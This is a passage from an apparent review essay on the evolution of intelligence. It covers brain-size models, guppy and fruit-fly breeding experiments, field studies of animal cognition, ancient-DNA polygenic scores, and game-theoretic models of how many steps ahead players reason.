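He found that selection in the model never acted directly on the brain. A female's fertility depends only on her number of mature follicles, the structures in the ovaries that release eggs. Since survival is the same for everyone, direct selection favours only more follicles. The brain evolves to be larger because mutations that enlarge it also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life, an association biologists call a genetic correlation.

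To find the direction in which brain size evolves, one multiplies the strength of selection on follicles at each age by the covariance between brain size and follicles at that age, then adds the results. The covariance is positive when larger brains go with more follicles. Suppose there are only two ages, and selection on follicles has a strength of 3 in youth and 1 in later life, because fewer females live that long. The covariance is −1 in youth, when growing a brain takes energy away from reproduction, and +4 later. The sum is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 4 = 1, so brains evolve to be larger. If the later covariance were +2, the sum would be −1 and brains would evolve to be smaller.

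González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a spandrel, a term that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture for a by-product of selection for something else. They acknowledge that the result follows from the assumptions about survival and fertility, and that a single model has given only a "relatively uncertain answer". They count it as support that some genes that affect skull shape are also active in female reproductive organs, but many genes are active in several organs, so this is weak evidence that brains grew for the sake of fertility.

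The word "by-product" also makes the result sound more surprising than it is. Ordinarily, a by-product does nothing to help the trait that selection favours. The redness of blood, for example, is a useless effect of the molecule that carries oxygen. In this model, however, a larger brain lets a female learn more skills, which bring in more energy for growing follicles. González-Forero suggests that growing a large brain in childhood brings benefits in adulthood. By his standard, body size and skill are by-products too, as is any trait that affects fertility only through follicles.

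What he calls total selection is more useful for our purposes because it includes a trait's indirect effects on fitness. For most of the model's early history, when brains were the size of *Homo habilis*'s, total selection on brain size was typically positive, so larger brains helped their owners reproduce. It became slightly negative as brains approached human size. A slightly smaller brain would then have raised fitness, but none evolved, because genes in the model control how a female spends her energy and can't adjust her brain size on its own. If this is right, the last part of the increase slightly reduced fitness.

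### The cultural brain hypothesis

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2018, the cultural brain hypothesis. They argue that brains evolved mainly to acquire, store and manage information, whether or not it concerns other animals. According to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026), the hypothesis assumes that larger brains lower fitness by using energy and taking longer to develop, that they can hold more useful knowledge, and that such knowledge raises fitness by helping an animal survive or have more young.

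An animal can get this knowledge by trial and error or by learning from others. In the model, most conditions favour trial and error. Animals come to depend mainly on social learning only if they copy accurately enough to do better than they would alone. Extreme dependence also requires a variety of others to learn from, some of whom know more than the rest. Under a narrow set of conditions, increases in brain size and knowledge reinforce each other, much as brains and memes did in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation. Muthukrishna and colleagues think this happened in humans.

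The cultural brain hypothesis explains the link between brain size and group size by treating companions as a source of knowledge, whereas the social brain hypothesis treats them as a problem the brain has to solve. It may also explain why hominin brain growth accelerated and why so few species have followed the same path. The hypothesis fits the energy model well, since a growing stock of knowledge would keep the returns to learning from falling quickly.

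One prediction is that animals that learn alone should have larger brains where their surroundings are complex and rich in calories, and that sociality should make little difference. Basava and colleagues tested this on octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates. Most of them live alone, die after breeding once and give their young little or no care, and many are cannibals, so they are unlikely to have evolved large brains to manage social bonds.

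The researchers went through 3,933 papers and found brain measurements for 79 species. Species living on or near the seafloor, where food is richer and more varied, had larger brains for their size than species of the open water. The estimated difference was 0.58 standard deviations (plausible range 0.08 to 1.07). Species that gather in groups had, if anything, slightly smaller brains than solitary ones (−0.26, range −0.60 to 0.17).

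These results are good evidence that a large brain doesn't require a complicated social life, but weaker evidence for the cultural brain hypothesis. The researchers had predicted that the link with sociality would be weak, absent or even negative, so only a clearly positive link would have counted against their prediction. A seafloor rich in food could also support large brains simply by supplying the energy they need. Large brains may also have evolved for different reasons in octopuses and hominins. Basava and colleagues mention a meta-analysis, mostly of mammals and birds, that found an overall positive relationship between sociality and cognition.

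### From a large brain to intelligence

We can measure the size of a hominin's brain from its skull, but we have to infer its intelligence. Larger brains tend to contain more neurons, and stone tools became more complex as hominin brains grew, so intelligence very probably increased too. But brain size is a rough guide when the differences are small. In González-Forero and Gardner's data, Neanderthal females had brains of about 1.44 kg and bodies of 66 kg, compared with 1.31 kg and 51 kg for modern humans. The Neanderthal brain was therefore heavier, but smaller relative to body size. Nobody knows which of these measures, if either, indicates who was more intelligent.

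Pure by-products do exist, but one that used as much energy as the brain would be under constant selection to shrink, so the brain's long growth is good evidence that it was useful. Even the spandrel model, the most radical alternative to selection for intelligence, depends on intelligence being useful, because brains in the model grow to human size only when females need skills to obtain energy and keep benefiting as they learn more.

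It is much less clear which mental abilities were useful. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, hominins benefited mainly from learning and remembering what others knew. According to the social brain hypothesis, they benefited from handling relationships, and according to the ecological hypothesis, from solving problems on their own. All three involve learning, but someone could be excellent at copying a handaxe and poor at planning a hunt. If selection favoured one of these abilities, general intelligence may have been partly a by-product.

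González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that human brains have become somewhat smaller within roughly the last 10,000 years. Their model also produces a decrease, but it is smaller than the real one and comes about 170,000 years too early. Human bodies have shrunk as well, which may explain part of the change. Another possible explanation is that people who can rely on their neighbours' knowledge need less of their own, as in the example of the two foragers. Groups could then have become more capable while selection favoured slightly smaller brains in individuals.

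## Fitness costs and benefits of better cognition in living populations

People differ a good deal in intelligence, partly because of their genes. This is odd if intelligence is such an advantage, because genes that increased it should have spread until nearly everyone had them, making us all smarter and more alike. Energy models of the hominin brain suggest one reason this didn't happen, which is that a big enough brain uses more energy than it helps to obtain. But these models rely heavily on assumed numbers. Biologists can investigate more directly by breeding animals to learn better, or by testing wild animals' cognition and recording which ones survive.

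### Algernon's law and its exceptions

*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) answers the puzzle with the rule that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon* whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last.

If one small genetic change made people much smarter and did no harm, mutation would have produced it again and again. A change that raises fitness by 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading each time it appears, but after 50 separate appearances, it is about 95% likely that at least one has spread. We would therefore expect everyone to have the change by now. If such a simple change is possible and people still don't have it, it probably does some harm.

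The rule covers only simple improvements, and one that depends on hundreds of genes isn't simple. Intelligence appears to depend on a very large number of genes with tiny effects, and selection on each one may be so weak that chance outweighs it. Mildly harmful mutations also keep arising, and selection takes many generations to remove them. People could therefore keep differing in intelligence for a very long time, even if higher intelligence were better for everyone.

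Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the same thought into a test for any proposed improvement to human beings. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the change is an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" According to *Evolution heuristic*, a forum encyclopedia entry, failing to answer creates a presumption against making the change. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer:

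- **Changed trade-offs.** Conditions are no longer those in which the trait evolved. A brain that needs more food is dangerous in a famine but not next door to a supermarket.
- **Different values.** Selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and people want other things too. A drug that made its users better mathematicians but less interested in having children would fail by the first standard and might succeed by the second.
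- **Limits on what evolution could reach.** An essay from the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, gives the examples of diamond tooth enamel and a titanium skeleton, which no animal has the means to grow. Other improvements are out of reach because the steps towards them do harm. If two mutations together raise the number of surviving young from 10 to 12, but either one alone lowers it to 9, selection will tend to remove each before the other turns up.

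Breeding experiments can help distinguish between these answers. If breeders can improve an animal's learning within a few generations, evolution could have done so too, so something else must have held the improvement back. We should then expect the improved animals to be worse off in some other way, at least under the conditions in which their ancestors lived.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

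Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger and smaller brains. Because they couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred three large-brained lines from the offspring of the 20% of pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and three small-brained lines from the offspring of the 20% with the smallest. After two generations, brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines.

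Researchers compared learning in large-brained and small-brained fish by putting a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, always with food beside the same number. When they later showed the cards without food, large-brained females were better at choosing the right one. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013, *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*).

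That article replies to two critics, Healy and Rowe, who doubted that the large-brained fish were cleverer. A larger brain needs more fuel, so these fish might have been hungrier and had more practice at finding the food. Kotrschal and colleagues answer that large-brained females were no keener to eat an unfamiliar pellet, though they tested only 24 fish and could easily have missed a modest difference. A more convincing experiment used no food. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), large-brained males were quicker to learn a maze that led to a female.

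The benefit may not extend to every kind of learning. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* describes a later test of 96 females from the same breeding programme, which had to keep relearning which choice brought a reward. Brain size made no difference to the learning strategies they used, although the lines by then differed by about 15% in brain size and 12% in number of neurons.

Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) next tested survival in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. They built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, with equal numbers of large-brained and small-brained males and females. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies, and counted the survivors every week for about three months. By the end, 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained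 ones. Survival did not really differ among males, at 38% for the large-brained and 40% for the small-brained.

The females may have survived by being more careful. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is dangerous. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* (van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues, 2015) found that large-brained females spent less time doing this. Large-brained males are more colourful, which attracts females but makes the males easier for predators to see. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that this visibility cancelled any benefit of their larger brains.

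Based on the unrounded figures, large-brained females were 1.15 times as likely to survive as small-brained females. That advantage would offset a reduction of roughly 13% in the number of young they produced (1 − 1/1.15), but a larger reduction would outweigh it. This estimate is only a guide, because the researchers counted young in laboratory tanks, where the fish had plenty of food and no predators.

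Large-brained guppies also died sooner in *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019), where the fish lived alone in tanks with ample food and no predators. Large-brained fish lived for 1,044 days on average and small-brained fish for 1,274, or 22% longer. The researchers had earlier found that large-brained guppies also have a weaker innate immune response, the body's first defence against infection. They suspect that energy spent on the brain leaves less for maintaining the rest of the body.

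Whether a larger brain benefits guppies therefore depends on what kills them. In the streams, more than half the fish died within about three months of the predator's arrival, so it hardly mattered that large-brained guppies would die of old age at about three years instead of three and a half. In a pond without predators, the shorter lifespan would matter more, and being better at escaping predators would give no advantage.

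Some researchers are cautious about these results. *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies* (Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues, 2022), which Kotrschal co-wrote, still described the evidence on predators and brain evolution as inconclusive. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped to develop the idea that large brains evolve at the expense of guts, would like to see similar experiments in mammals before extending the conclusion beyond guppies, she told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*.

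### Flies and wasps bred to learn

Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies directly for learning ability rather than for brain size. They offered flies two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine, and later offered both flavours again without the quinine. They bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not contained quinine, so flies that remembered which jelly to avoid left more descendants. The flies became better learners, but in 2003 the researchers reported that the flies' larvae had become worse at competing for scarce food.

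Flies bred for learning have shorter lives, according to a summary of such experiments in *The quick are the dead* (Madden, Langley and colleagues, 2018). Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that the trade-off works in both directions. Young flies from populations bred for long life learned almost 40% less well than usual, though the difference disappeared with age. Because the link appears in both kinds of experiment, it is much less likely that the short lives of the good learners were an accident of breeding.

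Flies can also lose learning ability without anyone selecting against it. Populations that had adapted to poor food over many generations evolved worse learning, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008). Male flies normally fight off rivals and court several females. Brian Hollis and Kawecki removed this competition by forcing them into monogamy, and after a few dozen generations the flies had become worse at learning, The New York Times (2014) reported. This fits the view that males benefit from learning partly by outcompeting each other, so that one male's gain is another's loss, as in Gavrilets and Vose's simulated contests for mates.

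Better learning seems to do some animals almost no harm. *What are the costs of learning?* reports on small wasps, bred to learn quickly, that lay their eggs in other insects. They lived as long as ordinary wasps, had as much body fat and laid as many eggs. But when the researchers stopped selecting for fast learning, it gradually declined towards its original level. If fast learning had done no harm, we would expect it to stay roughly where it was, so the decline suggests a disadvantage too small for the other measurements to detect. Even a small disadvantage can keep a trait from spreading if the benefit in the wild is also small.

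### Fast learners in the field

Laboratory animals don't have to avoid predators or find their way home, so several teams have tested animals' learning and then tracked the same individuals outdoors. The results conflict, even within bumblebees. The queen does most of the breeding in a bumblebee colony, so a worker contributes to fitness mainly through the food she brings back. Evans, Smith and Raine (2017), in *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees*, tested how well 85 workers learned to link a visual cue with food, then tracked their foraging in the field for the rest of their lives. Fast and slow learners collected food at similar rates, but the fast learners stopped foraging sooner and so collected less in total.

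An earlier experiment, cited in *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, found that colonies of fast learners did better under natural conditions. This doesn't directly contradict the result for individuals, because the experiment compared whole colonies, which may differ in health and in many other ways. In the later article, bees that quickly learned a link between a colour and food were no worse at unlearning it, which removes one possible reason why not all bees learn fast.

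Female Australian magpies with higher overall scores on cognitive tests also had greater reproductive success. Ashton, Ridley, Edwards and Thornton gave 56 wild magpies from 14 groups four tests of learning, memory and self-control. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, which suggests something like general intelligence. Birds from larger groups scored higher, and *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* reports that body size, food intake and fear of new things did not explain the difference.

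In *Smarter through group living?* (2018), Tom Smulders asks whether the common factor is cognitive. A magpie that is keener to get the food may need fewer attempts on all four tests without being any cleverer. The result is also difficult to use as evidence of selection. The magpie researchers think living in a large group trains its members, and young birds do not inherit training through their genes. If most of the variation came from group size, clever mothers could raise more young in every generation without the population evolving to be any cleverer.

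Madden and colleagues found the opposite in pheasants. They raised chicks by hand, taught them which of two places or colours marked a hidden mealworm, then switched the rule. They released the birds at ten weeks old into an open-topped pen on a farm, which the birds could leave for the surrounding countryside. Of 154 birds, 76 were alive 60 days later, and the survivors had been about 30% slower to learn the new rule than the birds that died. Learning the first rule quickly was associated with better survival in heavy birds but worse survival in light ones.

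There are reasons to be wary of this result. The researchers measured learning speed as the improvement between a bird's first 15 choices and its last 15. A bird that went from 20% correct to 80% would count as twice as fast as one that went from 60% to 90%, although the second bird scored higher at both the start and the end. In the first year, the researchers also presumed a bird dead once the cameras stopped recording it. Birds that learned the new rule quickly tended to be more adventurous, so some of those presumed dead might have left the site instead. Departures are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because only one of 30 radio-tagged birds turned up outside the site, and the effect was about as strong in the second year, when a bird counted as dead only if someone found its remains. But the second year's result was not statistically significant on its own.

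If slow relearning did help, it may be because the farm had full grain feeders that never moved, so a pheasant could do well by finding one and sticking to it. A more flexible bird that kept trying new places would meet more foxes and gain very little. Madden and colleagues accept that flexibility may be harmful only in such a place. They also mention that male prairie voles with poor spatial memory get lost, wander and meet more females.

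Most comparisons of this kind have found that better performers have higher fitness, whereas breeding experiments usually find that improved learning or larger brains have drawbacks. These results may disagree because some animals are healthier than others. A well-fed chick may learn faster and also live longer, even if learning doesn't help it survive. Breeding experiments largely avoid this problem because all the lines get the same food. But harmful genes can become common by chance in a small breeding population, and their effects then look like drawbacks of better learning or larger brains. Chance is a less likely explanation for the guppy results because they appeared in three separate pairs of lines.

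### Ten thousand years of human DNA

Geneticists can look for selection on human intelligence in DNA from ancient skeletons. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and from 6,438 modern people.

The researchers couldn't give intelligence tests to people known only from their skeletons, so they relied on polygenic scores. To build one, geneticists compare the DNA of very large numbers of living people and estimate how strongly each genetic variant is associated with a trait. They then calculate a person's score by multiplying the number of copies the person carries of each variant by that variant's estimated effect and adding up the results. Suppose three variants have estimated effects of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Someone with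 two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5. Real scores may use hundreds of thousands of variants.

Scores can change without any selection if one population moves in and replaces another, as happened repeatedly in Europe. Akbari and colleagues therefore measured how closely each person was related to every other, and asked whether the date at which people lived still helped to predict their variants. The precaution made an enormous difference for height. Without it, the height score showed an overwhelmingly significant trend, and with it the trend was no longer significant. The scores for several other traits still changed:

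| Polygenic score | Change over 10,000 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| **Household income** | +1.12 |
| **Walking pace** | +0.87 |
| **Intelligence test results** | +0.74 |
| **Years of schooling** | +0.63 |
| **Schizophrenia** | −0.74 |
| **Body fat percentage** | −1.04 |

Most of the increase in the scores for income, intelligence and schooling happened more than about 2,000 years ago, with little trend since. The researchers found no sign of selection on a score for brain volume. If the intelligence score reflects a real change, people evolved to think better without evolving larger brains.

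The change of 0.74 standard deviations is in the score, which predicts only a small part of how people differ in test results. It therefore doesn't translate into 11 IQ points, even though one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. If, for example, the score accounted for 4% of the variation in test results, a difference of one standard deviation in the score would go with a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in test results (the square root of 0.04). The whole change would then amount to 0.74 × 0.2 × 15, or about 2 IQ points. The true figure could be higher, because variants that the score leaves out may have changed as well.

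The household income row shows how hard it is to tell what selection was favouring. Stone Age villages had no household incomes, yet the income score rose more than the intelligence score, so the variants must have had some other effect that mattered at the time. Variants that raise the scores for intelligence, schooling and income also tend to lower traits related to type 2 diabetes. Selection might have favoured better thinking and lowered body fat as a side effect, or the reverse. Akbari and colleagues split the schooling score into a part related to cognition and a part related to other qualities. Both parts had risen, and they could not detect a difference between the two.

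### What a schooling score measures

Geneticists often study years of schooling because it is easy to ask about on a form, which gives them far larger samples than intelligence tests do. But people stay at school for many reasons. According to *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* (2026), variants that predict schooling are also associated with people's attitudes to risk and to waiting for rewards, and these associations vary with the environment in which people grew up. Someone could therefore have a high genetic score for schooling because their variants made them patient.

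The score can also reflect a person's upbringing. Parents who carry the variants may read more to their children or push them harder at school, and their children tend both to inherit the variants and to stay in school longer. Comparing siblings helps to separate the variants' effects from those of upbringing, because siblings share a home but inherit different variants. When Akbari and colleagues estimated the variants' effects this way, the schooling score still rose, though the evidence was much weaker (p-values between 0.016 and 0.029). The score also rose when they estimated the effects from people in East Asia, whose population history is separate from Europe's. The trend is therefore probably real, regardless of what the score measures.

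A variant's effect on schooling can also depend on the school system. *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary* found that the genetic score predicted schooling among 829 Hungarians about as well as among English people. It seemed to predict better for Hungarians who went to university after the fall of Communism, although the sample was too small to be sure. *Lottery, luck, or legacy*, a review of a book on genes and inequality, reports estimates that 17% to over 40% of the variation in schooling is genetic. It adds that the people in these studies are disproportionately wealthy and of European ancestry. It is therefore doubtful that their scores can be applied to Bronze Age farmers.

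The scores provide some evidence about intelligence. *A sequence variant associating with educational attainment also affects childhood cognition*, a study of Icelandic data, found that at least one variant associated with schooling also affects how children think. This link makes a long-term rise in the score interesting, but it does not show that intelligence rose.

### When selection changes direction

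Augustine Kong and colleagues, however, reported in 2017 that variants associated with more schooling had become less common in Iceland over the past century, because people who carried more of them had fewer children. Akbari and colleagues, who found a long-term increase, cite this decline as evidence that selection pressures have changed.

Such reversals happen with much simpler traits. One variant of the gene TYK2 makes people with two copies extremely vulnerable to tuberculosis. Akbari and colleagues found that the variant rose from almost nothing to about 9% of gene copies between roughly 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. Its effect on the body stayed the same, but they suggest it went from useful to dangerous as different diseases became common.

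Modern education may have had a similar effect on variants associated with schooling. A farmer in 3000 BC who planned well might have kept more of his children alive through the winter. In twentieth-century Iceland nearly all children survived, and someone who liked studying could spend much of their twenties at university and start a family late. In Bostrom and Sandberg's terms, the trade-offs changed, and people also began to value things that selection doesn't favour. Each generation of Icelanders still spent longer in school than the one before, despite the decline in the score, because schools expanded at the same time.

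## Players who reason more or fewer steps ahead

Whether thinking further ahead helps a player depends on how far ahead the other players think, much as the benefit of a large brain to a guppy depends partly on which predators live in its water. Game theorists can study this precisely with models in which they set how many steps ahead each player reasons and then let the successful types multiply.

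Suppose everyone in a large crowd chooses a number from 0 to 100, and people earn more the closer their number is to two-thirds of the average. Players who give no thought to the others choose at random, so their numbers average 50. A player who expects that average chooses 33, two-thirds of 50. A player who expects everyone else to choose 33 will choose 22, and one who expects 22 will choose 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the game's only equilibrium.

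Economists call these players level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on. In level-k reasoning, which *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) credits to the economist Rosemarie Nagel, a level-0 player picks at random and each higher level plays the best response to the level just below it. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy model, a level-3 player expects a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2, and knows how common each is.

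Players who reason the most steps ahead often do badly in the guessing game. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, cite an estimate that about 20% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, with fewer at each level above that. If the remaining 22% all name 15, the average is about 30 and the target is about 20. Level-2 players, who name 22, come closest. Someone who works out the equilibrium and names 0 misses the target by more than level-1 players do.

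### Being right without being smart

Game theorists usually assume that players are extremely intelligent. Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, asked whether evolution would produce such players and found no support for the idea, which he called a "wishful conjecture".

His population plays one game repeatedly, with random partners. Each "dumb" player is born with one strategy and always plays it. A "smart-1" player knows the payoffs, how many dumb players there are and what they play. It chooses only strategies that could be a best response to the population. A "smart-2" player can also predict the smart-1 players, a "smart-3" player can predict both, and so on. No smart player can predict others at the same level. If several strategies look reasonable, the player follows an inborn preference. Types that earn more than average become more common.

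Stahl's main result concerns games with only one rationalizable strategy, the one left after we repeatedly cross out every strategy that could not be a best response. In the guessing game, the average can't exceed 100, so nobody should name more than 67. If nobody does, nobody should name more than 44, then 30, and so on until only 0 remains. The prisoner's dilemma takes only one round, because defecting always earns more.

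Stahl finds that in these games, every dumb type dies out except the one born playing the rationalizable strategy, which survives indefinitely alongside the smart players. The smart players eventually all play that strategy too, so they earn exactly the same as the dumb players who were born with it.

Suppose half the defectors in the earlier prisoner's dilemma were smart and half were dumb. The cooperators would still disappear, leaving equal numbers of smart and dumb defectors, who would earn 1 each. If being smart reduced a player's payoff by 0.1 a round, smart players would earn 0.9, and their numbers would fall by 10% a generation relative to the dumb defectors. Stahl similarly found that if the reduction keeps growing with each level of smartness, only levels up to some limit can survive.

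He extended the result to games with several rationalizable strategies. Whenever the population's behaviour settles down, no surviving level of smartness has an advantage over any other. If it never settles down, dumb players still can't disappear permanently as long as smartness has a maximum level.

Stahl raised the objection that a dumb player who happens to be right has only been lucky, and that the luck should run out when the game changes. He replied that an inherited rule could distinguish between games, just as simple animals distinguish between objects. With ten games and two strategies in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of responses, and a player born with the right list would do as well as a smart one. He suggested that if there were infinitely many games, sorting them into a few kinds might be good enough.

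### Games that nobody has met before

Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, found conditions under which Stahl's reply fails. In the simplest version of their model, a first mover chooses Left or Right, and a second mover then picks one of the two outcomes on that side. Players know how much they value each outcome, but not how much anyone else values it. Each round uses four outcomes drawn at random from a stock that gains new outcomes over time.

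Naive first movers treat every unfamiliar game as a new problem and follow an inborn rule based on their own payoffs. Robalino and Robson generously assume that these players play perfectly the second time they meet a game. Sophisticated first movers learn which outcomes second movers prefer by watching what they choose.

Robalino and Robson illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys. A monkey on the losing side of a fight sometimes gives a false leopard alarm, and everyone scatters. It may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have given the call by accident and found that this ended the fight. In either case it would call again in the next fight, but only a monkey that understands the fear could exploit it in an entirely new situation.

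To see why novelty matters, suppose the outcomes on the left are worth 4 and 1 to the first mover, and those on the right are worth 3 and 2. If the second mover prefers the outcome worth 4 to the one worth 1, the first mover should go Left. Otherwise the first mover should go Right. The first mover can't tell which is true from their own payoffs, so a rule such as "avoid the side with the worst outcome" will be wrong about half the time. A sophisticated player who has seen second movers choose between the two outcomes on the left, perhaps in a different game, already knows which one they prefer and therefore which way to go.

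There are also far more games to learn than preferences. With 100 outcomes in the stock, there are about 100 million ways to fill the four places in the game, but only 4,950 pairs of outcomes. Suppose the population plays *M*^α rounds before the next outcome arrives, where *M* is the number of outcomes in the stock. If α is 2, a stock of 100 outcomes lasts for 10,000 rounds. A new outcome creates only about 100 new pairs, so sophisticated players have plenty of time to learn them. But if the stock started with one outcome, the population will have played only about 340,000 rounds in total by the end of those 10,000, so naive players will have met fewer than 1% of the possible games.

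In general, the total number of rounds grows roughly as *M*^(α+1) and the number of possible games as *M*⁴. Almost every game is therefore new to naive players when α is below 3, and sophisticated players can learn nearly all the preferences they need when α is above 1. Robalino and Robson proved that when α is between 1 and 3, sophisticated players who make the best use of what they have learned take over the population of first movers. With *A* actions at each move instead of two, the upper limit is *A*² − 1.

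In Stahl's model, the smart players' advantage disappears because some dumb players are born with the right answer and it stays right. In Robalino and Robson's model, there are only finitely many inborn rules, and each one gives the wrong answer in some of the new games that keep arising. They concede that for any particular sequence of games, some possible rule would have been right every time. But there are infinitely many possible rules, and one could identify that rule only by knowing the future. Every naive type in the population therefore keeps making mistakes at a steady rate, and the sophisticated players' advantage never disappears.

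A lasting advantage can outweigh a lasting drawback. If naive players choose wrongly in a quarter of games and lose 1 unit each time, sophisticated players will still spread when learning reduces their payoff by 0.1 units a game. Robalino and Robson add that naive players would need to remember whole games, so their memory might even require more resources than that of sophisticated players.

In the model, understanding others gives an assured advantage only when new outcomes arrive at a rate between the two limits. If they arrive too quickly, sophisticated players can't keep up either. If they arrive too slowly, naive players have seen most games before and might do better if sophistication has even a small drawback. The naive players are also rather weak opponents in one respect, because they carry nothing over from one game to the next. An animal that could roughly generalise about its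 rivals would be harder to beat.

### Learning a stranger's preferences in the laboratory

Robalino and Robson later joined Erik Kimbrough to find out whether people learn in this way. *Applying "Theory of Mind"* (Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson, 2017) first compares three kinds of learner in theory. The number of examples a naive learner needs grows as the fourth power of the number of outcomes. For someone who learns preferences pair by pair, it grows as the square. For a third learner, who also assumes that a person who prefers *z* to *y* and *y* to *x* will prefer *z* to *x*, it grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes. If the number of outcomes doubles, the three learners need 16, 4 and 2 times as many examples.

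They then recruited 174 participants and made half of them first movers. Each session lasted 90 rounds, with new random pairings every round, so participants had little reason to try to build a reputation. The games were built from seven outcomes, which allowed 105 different games but only 21 pairs of outcomes. Participants saw their own payoffs and a question mark in place of their partner's. After 30 rounds, the researchers removed every game in which a first mover could choose correctly without knowing the partner's preferences, either because one side was better whatever the partner chose or because it had the higher average payoff.

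First movers gradually improved. In an unfamiliar game, they were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose correctly if their own earlier partners had revealed the preferences they needed. If they could work out the answer only by combining several of those preferences, the gain was about 5 points, though the evidence was weak. Having encountered the same game before also added about 5 points. Participants could also see how everyone else in the session had played, but they showed no clear sign of learning from it.

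Participants who scored lower on a questionnaire about autistic traits were better at combining preferences. The gain was 13 points for someone near the low end of the scale, with no gain near the high end. Psychologists regard difficulty in reading other people's minds as one feature of autism, so this result is some evidence that the experiment measured a real social ability.

The experiment shows that people carry knowledge about others into new games, but far less reliably than the sophisticated players in the theory. It does not test the claim about evolution, because the researchers didn't vary the rate of novelty to see whether the advantage disappeared.

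### When deeper reasoning changes nothing

Understanding that other people have preferences takes much less reasoning than thinking ten steps ahead. In *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, Mohlin (2009) found that when players reproduce according to their payoffs, the levels of the cognitive hierarchy that survive depend heavily on the game.

In a coordination game, where players gain by making the same choice, every level above 0 makes the same choice. Level 0 dies out, and the others survive in whatever proportions they started with.

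In the snowdrift game, players who reason at different levels can coexist. A level-0 player cooperates half the time. Against such a player, with the payoffs from the neural-network simulations, defecting earns 4.5 on average and cooperating earns 3.5, so a level-1 player defects. A level-2 player expects defection and therefore cooperates. A level-3 player expects cooperation and therefore defects, as a level-1 player does.

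Cooperators and defectors earn the same when a quarter of all moves are cooperative. A population with 75% at level 1 and 25% at level 2 is therefore stable. If level 2 became more common, there would be too many cooperators, and level 1 would earn more until the balance returned. Mohlin proved that in games of this kind, no population made up of a single level is stable.

Deeper reasoning does win in what he calls Machiavellian games, where the best response to any trick is a slightly more devious one. He gives the example of two chimpanzees, Belle and Rock, whom Emil Menzel observed in the 1970s. Belle knew where the experimenters had hidden food, and Rock took it whenever she uncovered it. She began to sit on the food until Rock left, so he learned to push her aside and search. She then stopped short of the hiding place, and he searched a wider area. Eventually she waited for him to look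 away, and he sometimes wandered off, then turned around suddenly just as she was about to uncover the food.

The travelers' dilemma has the same structure. Two travelers each claim a sum between 2 and 200. If the claims are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. The best response to any claim above the minimum is to claim 1 less. In Mohlin's example, a level-1 player claims 196, and deeper players claim less. Natural selection then removes the shallower types, but the survivors gain little. Two players who both claim 200 get 200 each, whereas two who reason to the equilibrium get 2 each.

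The result changes if players who reason more steps ahead can recognise opponents who reason fewer. Suppose a level-1 player claims 196 and a level-2 player, anticipating this, claims 195. The level-2 player gets 197 and the level-1 player gets 193. But Mohlin assumes that two players at the same level recognise each other as equals and play the equilibrium, so two level-2 players get only 2 each. Once level 2 is common, level-1 players do much better. If these are the only two types, they do equally well when each makes up about half the population.

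Being known to be simple is an advantage here because a clever opponent then settles for taking a little less. The size of this advantage depends on the assumption about equals. Mohlin admits this assumption might look arbitrary, but he reports similar results with two alternatives. In another of his games, even players who choose at random can survive, because those who try to exploit them do very badly against each other.

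### Competition and coordination

Mohlin's players don't learn during a game. Devaine and colleagues simulated players who do, in two games repeated for up to 512 rounds. One was a zero-sum version of the hide-and-seek game that the chimpanzees played. In the other, the battle of the sexes, the players gain only if they make the same choice, but each has a different favourite.

A level-0 player in these simulations tracks how often the opponent chooses each option. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent does this and works out what the opponent expects. A level-2 player also has to work out whether the opponent is at level 0 or level 1, and the pattern continues up to level 4.

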